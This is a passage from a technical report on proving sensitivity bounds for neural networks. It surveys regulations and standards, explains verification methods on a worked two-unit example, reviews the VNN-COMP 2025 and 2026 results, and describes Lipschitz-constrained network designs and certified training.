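The FAA's objection matters a great deal for sensitivity limits because careful developers have produced networks that tiny perturbations can fool. A carefully documented process can reduce mislabelled images and make training repeatable, but it cannot replace a measurement or proof of how much the finished network's output changes when its input changes. A bound on that sensitivity holds however the network was trained. Since a proof about the wrong inputs is of little use, process evidence is still necessary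 to show that the ODD and the test images represent real flights.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies across most of the economy. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and their makers can use backup systems to achieve this. Where appropriate, makers must also take measures against adversarial examples, which the Act mentions by name. The Act doesn't define an appropriate level or mention formal methods.

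Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the level of robustness that its maker has tested and that users can expect. The Act does not specify a metric for robustness, so one maker could state accuracy under sensor noise and another a certified radius, and a buyer could not compare them.

European standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. A joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is drafting them. Once the EU has officially recognised a standard, a maker that follows it will be legally presumed to comply. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

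Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft. Article 108 instead amends EU aviation law to require rulemakers to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response. When aircraft makers have to comply therefore depends on EASA's rulemaking. Other articles of the Act make a similar arrangement for cars, so vehicle rules could contain a robustness requirement worded quite differently from Article 15.

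### Standards in other sectors

Many AI standards exist, but few cover the robustness of neural networks. In *Review of EU and international standards*, written for a European research project, Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026) collected 886 published and draft standards from five committees that deal with AI, information security and testing. They judged 28 of the published standards relevant to the project and selected two for detailed study, both from the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural network robustness. One of these, ISO/IEC 24029-2, is the source of the four properties in the previous section.

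In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and car makers use it voluntarily alongside existing vehicle safety standards. The developer identifies what could go wrong on the road, derives safety requirements for the AI component, and presents the evidence that it meets them as a structured argument. For instance, if late braking could injure a pedestrian, the developer has to work out how reliably the network must detect pedestrians in glare. The result could be a precise sensitivity limit, but another developer could reach a different limit for a similar car.

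ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, applies to safety equipment in general. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can use existing safety standards for Class I and need additional methods for Class II. For Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. Neural networks probably belong in Class II at best, and robustness certificates could be one of the additional methods. The document discusses resistance to malicious inputs, but as a technical report it contains no requirements. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, TS 22440, that is meant to include requirements.

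The process industry sets numerical limits on failure rates, but not on sensitivity. IEC 61511 covers automatic safety systems in plants such as refineries, including systems that close a valve when the pressure gets too high. Each protective function has a safety integrity level (SIL), which limits how often it may fail when needed. The failure rate must be below 1 in 100 at SIL 2 and below 1 in 1,000 at SIL 3. The standard also requires designers to identify the extremes of temperature, humidity, electromagnetic interference and similar conditions, much like OIML's list of influence quantities.

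A robustness certificate doesn't translate directly into a SIL. Suppose a network reads a camera image of a pressure gauge, and engineers have proved that its reading stays accurate under every disturbance in a certain set. If conditions fall outside that set in 1 of every 500 emergencies, the network could fail in all of those cases. That would use up a fifth of the failures allowed at SIL 2 and be twice the number allowed at SIL 3. To calculate a failure rate, engineers therefore need to know how often real disturbances fall outside the proven set, which the proof doesn't establish.

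IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, is unusual in rating techniques for each SIL. Its 2010 edition recommends formal methods for specifying software at SIL 2 and 3, and highly recommends them at SIL 4. At all three levels, it advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults. This advice predates the current generation of neural networks and covers only that use, but it gives an assessor a reason to be sceptical of them.

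For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled software in January 2025. It recommends testing on data representative of the intended patients and reporting results for subgroups, and it names manipulated inputs as a security threat. The manufacturer proposes the performance targets. Separate FDA guidance lets a manufacturer get approval in advance for certain kinds of retraining, provided that each new version passes the tests in an agreed plan. The FDA does not require a limit on sensitivity, but the plan could include one as a test, which would help with the problem that retraining can change every weight.

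In November 2024, the European space standards body issued a machine learning handbook (ECSS, 2024) that covers robustness to input changes and the robustness of control loops that contain a neural network. One of its diagrams represents a control loop as a linear system with quadratic constraints. For example, a ReLU with input $x$ and output $z$ always satisfies $z(z - x) = 0$. Engineers can use such constraints to extend the stability analysis of conventional flight controls to loops that contain a network. ECSS handbooks are advisory, so a space agency that wants a particular margin has to put it in the contract.

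### Comparison

| Instrument | Legal force | What it says on robustness | Sets a numerical limit on sensitivity? | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance; EASA can make concept-paper objectives binding for a project | Stability over the whole ODD; robustness in adverse conditions | No, the applicant does | Promising, but "limited to local evaluations" |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Robustness is part of AI trustworthiness | None in EASA's summary | Not in EASA's summary |
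| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Extends the framework to more kinds of AI and to Level 3 | None in EASA's announcement | Not in EASA's announcement |
| FAA roadmap and issue papers | Roadmap not binding; issue papers settle the evidence for one project | Sensitivity is one of six characteristics the FAA has described to industry | No, the applicant does | Not among the six characteristics |
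| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft; voluntary unless regulators adopt it | Verification of the trained model against its requirements | Not final | Not final |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding law, with high-risk duties postponed; indirect for aircraft and cars | "Appropriate level" of robustness; measures against adversarial examples | No | Not mentioned |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Voluntary | Defines stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability | No, the developer does | Its main subject |
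| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Developer derives requirements from hazards on the road | No | Not required |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Report without requirements | Discusses resistance to malicious inputs | No | Not required |
| FDA guidance | Recommendations | Tests on representative patients; manipulated inputs as a threat | No, the manufacturer proposes targets | Not required |
| IEC 61511 | Voluntary, though regulators often treat it as good practice | Designers identify extreme operating conditions | No, but it limits the probability of failure | Ranked by SIL in the related IEC 61508 |
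| ECSS handbook | Advice | Robustness to input changes and of control loops | No binding limit | Shows a mathematical approach for control loops |

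## How can a bound be proved for a network that is already trained?

Quick verification methods give loose bounds, and exact ones may not finish. The small network from the first section is enough to show the difference:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

This time each input can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the requirement is that $y$ never exceeds 2.5. The requirement holds because $y$ is at most 2, which it reaches whenever $x_1 = 1$. Below, $a_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $a_2 = x_1 - x_2$ are the inputs to the two ReLU units, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are their outputs.

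### Interval propagation

The simplest method replaces every number in the network with a range and calculates the ranges layer by layer. If the inputs to a layer lie within distances $r$ of a centre $c$, the weighted sums $Wx + b$ lie within $|W|\,r$ of $Wc + b$, where $|W|$ is the table of weights without their minus signs. In the example, the centre is (0, 0) and both distances are 1, so

$$|W|\,r = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\ 2\end{pmatrix}$$

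Both $a_1$ and $a_2$ therefore lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLU step, $z_1$ and $z_2$ lie between 0 and 2. So $y$ lies between 0 and 4, which does not prove the requirement.

The bound is loose because the calculation allows $z_1$ and $z_2$ to both be 2, which cannot happen at any single input. Interval propagation takes only about as much computation as running the network twice, so network size is rarely an obstacle. But the bounds tend to get looser with every layer, and for a deep network with ordinary training the final range is often too wide to prove anything.

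### Linear relaxation

A tighter method keeps track of how each unit's output depends on the inputs. This is easy for a stable unit, whose $a$ never changes sign. If $a$ is never negative, the unit returns $z = a$, and if it is never positive, the unit returns $z = 0$. A unit is unstable if $a$ ranges from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$. Its graph then has a bend, and the tightest straight line above the graph joins its two ends:

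$$z \le \frac{u\,(a - l)}{u - l}$$

With $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, this becomes $z \le a/2 + 1$. Adding the lines for the two units gives

$$y \le \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1 + \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1 = x_1 + 2 \le 3$$

The bound improves from 4 to 3 because $x_2$ cancels out, but it still does not prove the requirement.

CROWN, a method from 2018, extends this idea to many layers. It starts with a formula for the output in terms of the last layer's units, replaces each unit with a straight line, and works backwards until the formula contains only the network's inputs. The formula's largest value over a box of inputs is then simple to find, because each input can be set to whichever end of its range makes the result larger.

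Lower bounds need straight lines below the graph. Any line $z \ge \alpha a$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is valid, but some give tighter bounds than others. With $\alpha = 1$ for both units, the bound is $y \ge 2x_1 \ge -2$. With $\alpha = 0$ for both, it is $y \ge 0$, which is exact. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for the best slopes with the same kind of optimisation used in training networks.

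Curves can be tighter than straight lines. A ReLU unit always satisfies $z(z - a) = 0$, the equation that the European space handbook uses for control loops. Adding this equation for the two units and rearranging gives

$$(y - x_1)^2 + (z_1 - z_2 - x_2)^2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2 \le 2$$

Therefore $y - x_1$ is at most $\sqrt{2}$, so $y$ is at most $1 + \sqrt{2} \approx 2.41$, which proves the requirement. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) tightens such bounds further by using dependencies between units. Software can find the right combination of equations by solving a type of optimisation problem called a semidefinite program. The computation required rises steeply with the number of units, so most verifiers use straight lines and split the problem into cases instead.

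### Abstract interpretation

Interval propagation and linear relaxation both fit into abstract interpretation, a framework developed for analysing ordinary programs. The designer of a verifier chooses a family of shapes, such as boxes, to represent sets of values, and writes a rule for each operation in the network. Each rule takes one shape and returns another that contains every possible result. If every rule is sound in this sense, the analysis of the whole network is sound at any depth, and supporting a new type of layer requires only a new rule.

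A popular shape is the zonotope, which represents each quantity as a sum of terms that can vary independently between −1 and 1. Let $x_1 = e_1$ and $x_2 = e_2$. The output of an unstable unit with $a$ between −2 and 2 always lies between $a/2$ and $a/2 + 1$, so the rule for ReLU replaces it with $a/2 + 1/2 + e/2$, where $e$ is a new term for the error. Adding the two units gives

$$y = e_1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_4$$

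which lies between −1 and 3. The terms in $e_2$ cancel, as $x_2$ did before. The upper bound matches the one from linear relaxation, but the lower bound is worse than the 0 from plain intervals, so it can pay to combine several shapes. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, uses zonotopes, and so does CORA, from the Technical University of Munich.

### Splitting into cases

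Once the signs of $a_1$ and $a_2$ are fixed, the network is linear and its maximum is easy to find:

| $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Formula for $y$ | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | $2x_1$ | 2 |
| Positive | Negative | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 |
| Negative | Positive | $x_1 - x_2$ | 2 |
| Negative | Negative | 0 | 0 |

The largest value in any case is 2, which is the true maximum. But a large network has far too many cases to list.

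Branch and bound is a way to skip most of them. The verifier first bounds the whole problem by linear relaxation, which gives 3 here. That is above 2.5, so it splits on the sign of $a_1$. If $a_1$ is negative, then $z_1 = 0$ and

$$y \le \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1 \le 2$$

This half needs no further work, whatever the sign of $a_2$. If $a_1$ is positive, then $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and

$$y \le x_1 + x_2 + \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1 \le 3$$

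The verifier splits this half again on the sign of $a_2$ and gets 2 both times. This proves the requirement with three final cases instead of four. In a large network, whether the proof finishes depends on which cases the verifier can skip.

After a split, the verifier should also use the new information about the sign. When $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both positive, for example, $y = 2x_1$. Over the whole square of inputs this could be as low as −2, although $y$ is never negative. Because $a_1$ and $a_2$ are positive in this case, subtracting positive multiples of them from $y$ still gives a valid lower bound:

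$$y \ge 2x_1 - \beta_1 (x_1 + x_2) - \beta_2 (x_1 - x_2)$$

With $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 1$, the right-hand side is exactly 0. The verifier α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, searches for good values of both α and β and uses graphics processors to handle many cases at once. It also adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of unit outputs.

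A verifier can split the inputs instead of the units. Cutting the example's square of inputs into quarters and applying linear relaxation to each gives a largest bound of exactly 2.5, which is just enough. Smaller squares would bring the bound closer to 2. Splitting the inputs works well for a network with five inputs but not for one with thousands.

Many verifiers first run an attack. If it finds a counterexample, there is nothing left to prove.

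### Mixed-integer and satisfiability solvers

Engineers can also translate the problem into a form that general-purpose solvers accept. Mixed-integer programming handles optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as airline scheduling. Each unstable unit gets a switch $d$, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge a, \qquad z \le u\,d, \qquad z \le a - l\,(1 - d), \qquad d \in \{0, 1\}$$

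These constraints force $z = a$ if $d = 1$ and $z = 0$ if $d = 0$. A solver that maximises $z_1 + z_2$ under these constraints gets 2.

Such solvers usually begin by letting $d$ take fractional values. At the input (1, 0), setting both switches to 0.75 allows both units to return 1.5, for a total of 3. This is the same bound that linear relaxation gives, and the solver then branches on the switches to improve it. Tight values of $l$ and $u$ make the search much faster. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN calculates these values itself and passes the rest of the problem to a mixed-integer solver.

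The encoding is exact only for units made of straight pieces, such as ReLU. Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026) handle curved units in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* by replacing each curve with straight pieces and an allowance for the error. More pieces reduce the error but make the problem harder to solve, so their method divides a fixed number of pieces among the units to minimise the worst-case error in the output. They tested it on networks with 20 to 22,000 parameters.

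Satisfiability solvers instead search for a counterexample, in this case an input for which $y$ exceeds 2.5. Showing that none exists proves the requirement. Reluplex, introduced in 2017, extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It first ignores the ReLU steps and looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints. It then repairs any unit whose $z$ does not match its $a$, and splits into cases only if the repairs keep failing. Marabou is its successor.

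NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, also learns from failed attempts. Suppose it first assumes that $a_1$ is negative. Then $z_1 = 0$ and $y$ is at most 2, so no counterexample is possible, and the solver records that any counterexample must have a positive $a_1$. By the same reasoning, $a_2$ must be positive. But if both are positive, $y = 2x_1$, which is also at most 2, so no possibilities remain and the requirement holds. In a large network, one such recorded fact can eliminate an enormous number of combinations.

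### Why the exact problem is hard

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". Here the evidence is a list of which units are active. With those fixed, the network is linear, and standard algorithms can quickly find a counterexample that activates exactly those units, if one exists. "Complete" means the question is at least as hard as every other question in NP.

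To show this, researchers turn logic puzzles into networks. The competition benchmark SAT ReLU does the same with 100 random logical formulas, and a slightly simplified version of its construction works as follows. Let $p$, $q$ and $r$ be inputs that stand for true (1) or false (0). The condition "$p$ or $q$ or not $r$" fails only if $p$ and $q$ are 0 and $r$ is 1. The unit

$$\text{ReLU}(r - p - q)$$

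returns 1 for that combination and 0 for the other seven. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so the network needs a penalty for those:

$$\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$$

For $x$ between 0 and 1, this is zero only when $x$ is 0 or 1. If the network adds one unit for every condition and one penalty for every input, its output is zero only if all the inputs are 0 or 1 and all the conditions hold. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether this output stays above zero could solve any such puzzle quickly. Nobody knows an algorithm that can do this, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The network has only one hidden layer, so even shallow networks can be hard to verify.

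NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many actual problems are much easier. In the 2025 competition, three of the seven tools solved all 100 of the networks built from logical formulas, some of which had 100 inputs. NP-completeness also doesn't affect interval propagation or a single pass of linear relaxation, which are fast because they don't have to be exact. But nobody can guarantee in advance that an exact proof will finish, so an engineering requirement needs a time limit and a rule for unfinished proofs.

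### What makes a network hard to verify

Verification time depends more on the number of unstable units than on the total number of units, and the number of unstable units depends on the size of the perturbation set. Within 0.1 of the input (0.5, 0.2), both $a_1$ and $a_2$ stay positive, so the example network reduces to $y = 2x_1$ and linear relaxation gives the exact range of 0.8 to 1.2 without any splitting. Over the whole square, both units are unstable. A verifier can therefore often prove robustness at a small radius but run out of time at a larger one.

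Two networks can also compute the same function and differ in how hard they are to verify. A unit whose $a$ always lies between 1 and 3 is stable and returns $a$. The formula

$$2 + \text{ReLU}(a - 2) - \text{ReLU}(2 - a)$$

gives the same result, but both of its units are unstable. At $a = 2$, where the true value is 2, linear relaxation now allows values up to 2.5. A benchmark called Relusplitter makes existing networks harder by turning stable units into unstable ones without changing what the network computes. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of its cases, PyRAT 35% and a third tool, nnenum, only 11%.

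Depth makes this worse because loose bounds in one layer can make units in the next layer look unstable. Suppose the example's output feeds into another unit, $\text{ReLU}(y - 2.5)$. This unit always returns zero, but a verifier using only the bound $y \le 3$ must allow for values up to 0.5. In a network with dozens of layers, such errors accumulate.

Attention layers, the main component of transformers, are even harder to bound. They compute weighted averages whose weights also depend on the input. Suppose two weights add up to 1, each can vary between 0.2 and 0.8, and both numbers being averaged are 1. The average is always 1, but interval propagation gives a range of 0.4 to 1.6 because it ignores the link between the weights. Linear relaxation keeps some of this link, but it has to approximate products, exponentials and divisions as well as simple activation functions.

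### The 2025 competition

The best evidence on what verifiers can do comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* ranks seven tools on 16 main benchmarks, with nine more in an extended track. Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers ran the tools on cloud computers of equal cost and allowed up to six hours in total per benchmark. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and running out of time carried no penalty.

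α,β-CROWN came first, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. These are some of the results for the top two:

| Task | Inputs | Parameters | Cases | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% | 99% |
| Malware classification | About 4,000 | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 100% | 97% |
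| Small images, fully connected networks | 784 or 3,072 | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 85% | 84% |
| Photographs, 200 categories (TinyImageNet) | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 | 88% | 77% |
| Photographs, 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 65% | 56% |
| Photographs, small transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 63% | 34% |
| Photographs, VGG-16 | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 100% | Not entered |

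The time limits were 20 seconds for the sentences, 116 seconds for ACAS Xu, and 100 seconds for the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer cases.

On the main benchmarks, the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of about 2,700 cases, or 95%. This figure slightly overstates the tool's ability because 40% of the cases involve tiny sentence classifiers. Almost all of the unsolved cases came from the table's three image benchmarks that have 784 to 9,408 inputs and use non-transformer networks. The solved cases also include those where the tool showed that a network was not robust by finding a counterexample. There were 1,082 of these, including 647 of the 1,080 solved cases for the sentence classifiers.

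The organisers let the researchers who proposed benchmarks select difficult cases, so the shares are not certified accuracy either. For CIFAR-100, these researchers removed images that basic CROWN could already verify. For the transformers, they also removed images for which an attack succeeded. A verifier would probably solve a larger share of ordinary test images.

The winner solved all of the VGG-16 cases, even though VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the small transformers. Parameter count is therefore a poor predictor of how hard a case is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 cases allowed only one pixel to change, which leaves most units stable, while the transformer cases allowed every pixel to change by 1/255.

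### When verifiers disagree

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is harder to check. The VNN-COMP organisers count a proof as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so the actual number of wrong proofs may be higher than the known number.

In 2025, the organisers also discovered that some counterexamples worked on one computer but not on another, because of rounding. They scored the competition twice, once without any tolerance and once with a tolerance of one millionth. These were the wrong answers on the main benchmarks, including cases in which a tool failed to supply a counterexample:

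| Tool | Without tolerance | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

SobolBox estimates the output range by sampling, so it is not sound, and its developer does not claim that it is. NNV's 19 errors were all on CIFAR-100, where it reported proofs for 190 of the 200 cases. Its developers had added a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain both the high number of reported proofs and the errors.

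SoundnessBench tests soundness directly. Its networks have hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find, so any reported proof is probably the result of a bug. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its team designed the benchmark. NeuralSAT found 30 and reported 12 proofs, while CORA found none and reported 18 proofs. Without the tolerance, the 30 reported proofs earned points. An engineer choosing a verifier should look at its errors before its speed. The organisers want future entrants to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

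### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger contest, with 13 tools and 3,618 cases, in which α,β-CROWN won again. The main track grew to 24 benchmarks, partly because the small transformers, VGG-16 and Relusplitter moved into it from the extended track.

Second place went to vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It combines most of the methods above, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound. Fast verifiers are evidently becoming easier to write, but a high score doesn't show that a verifier's code is free of errors, and few people may have read vibecheck's code closely.

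An entry called SuperSimple came ninth, ahead of four other tools, though some of those entered far fewer benchmarks. It runs an attack, then tries linear relaxation, and stops if neither gives an answer, without splitting the problem into cases. Its developer submitted it partly to show how much an engineer without specialist knowledge can prove.

The organisers also now require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the permitted set. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the organisers no longer treat a competing proof as wrong, so two tools that contradict each other can both earn points.

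A new version of the competition's property format can describe several networks or several runs of one network, which global robustness requires. Several new benchmarks in the extended track use it to compare networks or to check that an output only rises as an input rises. Such properties are new for most verifiers.

### The scale at which proofs succeed

Verifiers now work well if a network has few inputs. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved every case in every benchmark whose networks had 30 inputs or fewer. Some of these networks were image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. A verifier can handle networks this large because it can cut a five-dimensional box of inputs into small pieces.

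For image classifiers with a few million parameters, verifiers can settle many cases within minutes if each pixel changes only slightly, but a substantial share remain unresolved. For transformers, the 2025 results cover networks with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, whereas commercial transformers can have billions. The networks in those results classified only about 60% of unaltered images correctly, and one standard type of layer had been replaced to make them easier to verify.

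These proofs are local, so the total computing time also depends on how many inputs a requirement covers. The landing-camera requirement needs proofs for 299 images. At 100 seconds each, that takes about eight hours, which is practical for an engineering project. The bigger problem is that all of them must finish, and most of the wildfire team's proofs did not, even with four hours each.

Allowing more time has limited benefit, even for networks trained to be easy to verify. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen prepared six such image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 attempts, 2,994 reached the limit without finishing, using about 35 days of computing in total.

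The unfinished proofs can also make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. These are the results for two of the six, on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel:

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Unfinished | Possible range of robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% to 74.6% |

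The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wider one could be more robust if most of its unfinished cases are safe. An engineer choosing between them can rely only on what the verifier proved, and so would have to pick the standard network even if it is less robust.

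## Can a network be built so that its sensitivity is bounded?

Engineers can avoid unfinished proofs by designing a network whose Lipschitz constant they know before training starts. Computing a guarantee for a new image then takes about as long as running the network once. But these networks misclassify more ordinary images than unconstrained ones do, and researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is avoidable.

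### Multiplying the layers' norms

A layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input. ReLU never stretches a change, so a network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' norms. Three layers of norm 2 give a bound of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and twenty give a bound of over a million.

This bound is exact only if every layer can stretch the same change to the full. Consider two layers with the weights

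$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

and a ReLU step between them. The first layer doubles changes in $x_1$ and halves changes in $x_2$, and the second does the opposite. Both have norm 2, so the product is 4, but the true constant is 1 because the doubling and halving cancel out. In networks with ordinary training, the directions that successive layers stretch most rarely line up, so the product is usually far too high.

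LipSDP, a method from 2019, gets a tighter bound by treating each unit separately. If a ReLU unit's input changes by $\Delta a$, its output changes by some $\Delta z$ that is no larger, so $\Delta z^2 \le \Delta a^2$. In the example, multiplying this inequality by 0.25 for the first unit and by 4 for the second gives

$$\|\Delta y\|^2 = 0.25\,\Delta z_1^2 + 4\,\Delta z_2^2 \ \le\ 0.25\,(2\Delta x_1)^2 + 4\,(0.5\,\Delta x_2)^2 = \|\Delta x\|^2,$$

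which proves that the constant is at most 1. LipSDP finds the best multipliers by solving a semidefinite program, so it suits small controllers better than large image classifiers.

A better estimate of a network's Lipschitz constant doesn't make the network less sensitive. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) examined an ordinary classifier on a CIFAR-10 image. The top score led by 10.2, but a perturbation with an L2 size of about 0.07 eliminated that lead, so no valid certificate for that image could have a larger radius, however good the estimate. A classifier designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

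### From a margin to a safe radius

Suppose a classifier's list of scores has an L2 Lipschitz constant of $L$. A perturbation of size $r$ then moves the list by at most $Lr$. The most harmful way to use this movement is to lower the top score and raise the runner-up by the same amount $s$. The list then moves by $\sqrt{s^2 + s^2} = \sqrt{2}\,s$, so $s$ is at most $Lr/\sqrt{2}$, and the gap between the two scores shrinks by at most $2s = \sqrt{2}\,Lr$. If the top score leads by $m$, the label therefore cannot change as long as

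$$r < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

With $L = 1$ and $m = 0.5$, the safe radius is about 0.35. A perturbation of size 0.3 can reduce the lead by at most 0.42, which leaves 0.08. If the inputs and scores are both measured in the L-infinity norm, every score can move by the full $Lr$, so the factor is 2 instead of $\sqrt{2}$. The formula doesn't involve the correct label, so a wrong answer with a large lead also gets a large radius.

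For a network that outputs a quantity, the guaranteed tolerance of $L\varepsilon$ can meet part of the specimen requirement for the landing camera. The requirement allows each pixel to change by up to 0.004. In a million-pixel image, that change has an L2 size of up to 4, so a constant $L$ of 0.5 m per unit would meet the 2 m tolerance. But raising the brightness of every pixel by 0.05 is a change of L2 size 50, so the same constant guarantees only a 25 m tolerance.

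Lowering the constant to 0.04 would reduce that figure to 2 m. But if moving the aircraft 5 m sideways changes the image by an L2 size of 16, as the vanishing pedestrian did in the first section, the estimate could then move by only about 0.6 m instead of the required 3 m. Engineers would therefore need another method to handle brightness changes, such as a verifier that uses the formula for contrast and brightness.

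### Layers that cannot stretch a change

Designers usually limit every layer to a norm of 1, so that the product of the norms is also at most 1. The simplest way is to divide each layer's weights by the layer's norm, but this can leave some directions much weaker than others. If ten layers in a row each shrink a change in the same direction to a quarter of its size, the change ends up about a million times smaller, and the network can hardly use it. The usual estimate of the norm also approaches the true value from below, so stopping the calculation early underestimates the norm and makes the certified radius too large.

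Orthogonal layers avoid the shrinking because they preserve the length of every change. In two dimensions, they are rotations and reflections. A designer can encourage orthogonality with a penalty during training, but this only brings the weights close to it. A more reliable way is to calculate the weights with a formula that always returns an orthogonal layer. For example, the matrix exponential gives

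$$\exp\begin{pmatrix}0 & -t\\ t & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\cos t & -\sin t\\ \sin t & \cos t\end{pmatrix},$$

which is a rotation by the angle $t$. Training can set $t$ to any value without breaking the limit. It is also possible to change the training algorithm so that each step leads from one orthogonal layer to another. These layers used to be slow, but *Orthogonium* (2026), which presents a software library for them, reports a slowdown of only about 10% compared with ordinary convolutions on ImageNet.

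ReLU fits poorly into networks whose layers are limited to a norm of 1. The function $|x|$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. But both layers have a norm of $\sqrt{2}$, and scaling them down to 1 gives only $|x|/2$. Many designs instead sort pairs of numbers, which preserves length because it only rearranges them. Sorting $x/\sqrt{2}$ and $-x/\sqrt{2}$, subtracting the smaller from the larger, and multiplying by $1/\sqrt{2}$ gives exactly $|x|$ with both layers at a norm of 1.

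Brau and colleagues cite proofs that some designs with these limits can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so limiting each layer need not rule out functions that meet the overall limit. They know of no such proof for networks with several outputs, which include most classifiers.

Transformers are harder to adapt. Attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, so their sensitivity grows with the size of the input, much as the slope of $x^2$ grows with $x$. An attention layer therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. Pixel values are limited, so a finite constant exists for images, but it can be very large. Researchers have designed replacements for attention that have a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

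A low Lipschitz constant $L$ is of little use if the margins, the leads of the correct score over the next highest, are also tiny, so training has to enlarge them. A common method is to penalise the network whenever the margin is less than $\sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target radius. With $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 36/255$, the required margin is about 0.2.

### Certified training

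Certified training leaves the layers unconstrained and includes calculated bounds in the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Suppose interval propagation shows that, under the permitted perturbations, the "cat" score for a photograph of a cat stays between 2 and 5 and the "dog" score between 1 and 3. The training program calculates the loss as though the scores were 2 for cat and 3 for dog, then adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case loss.

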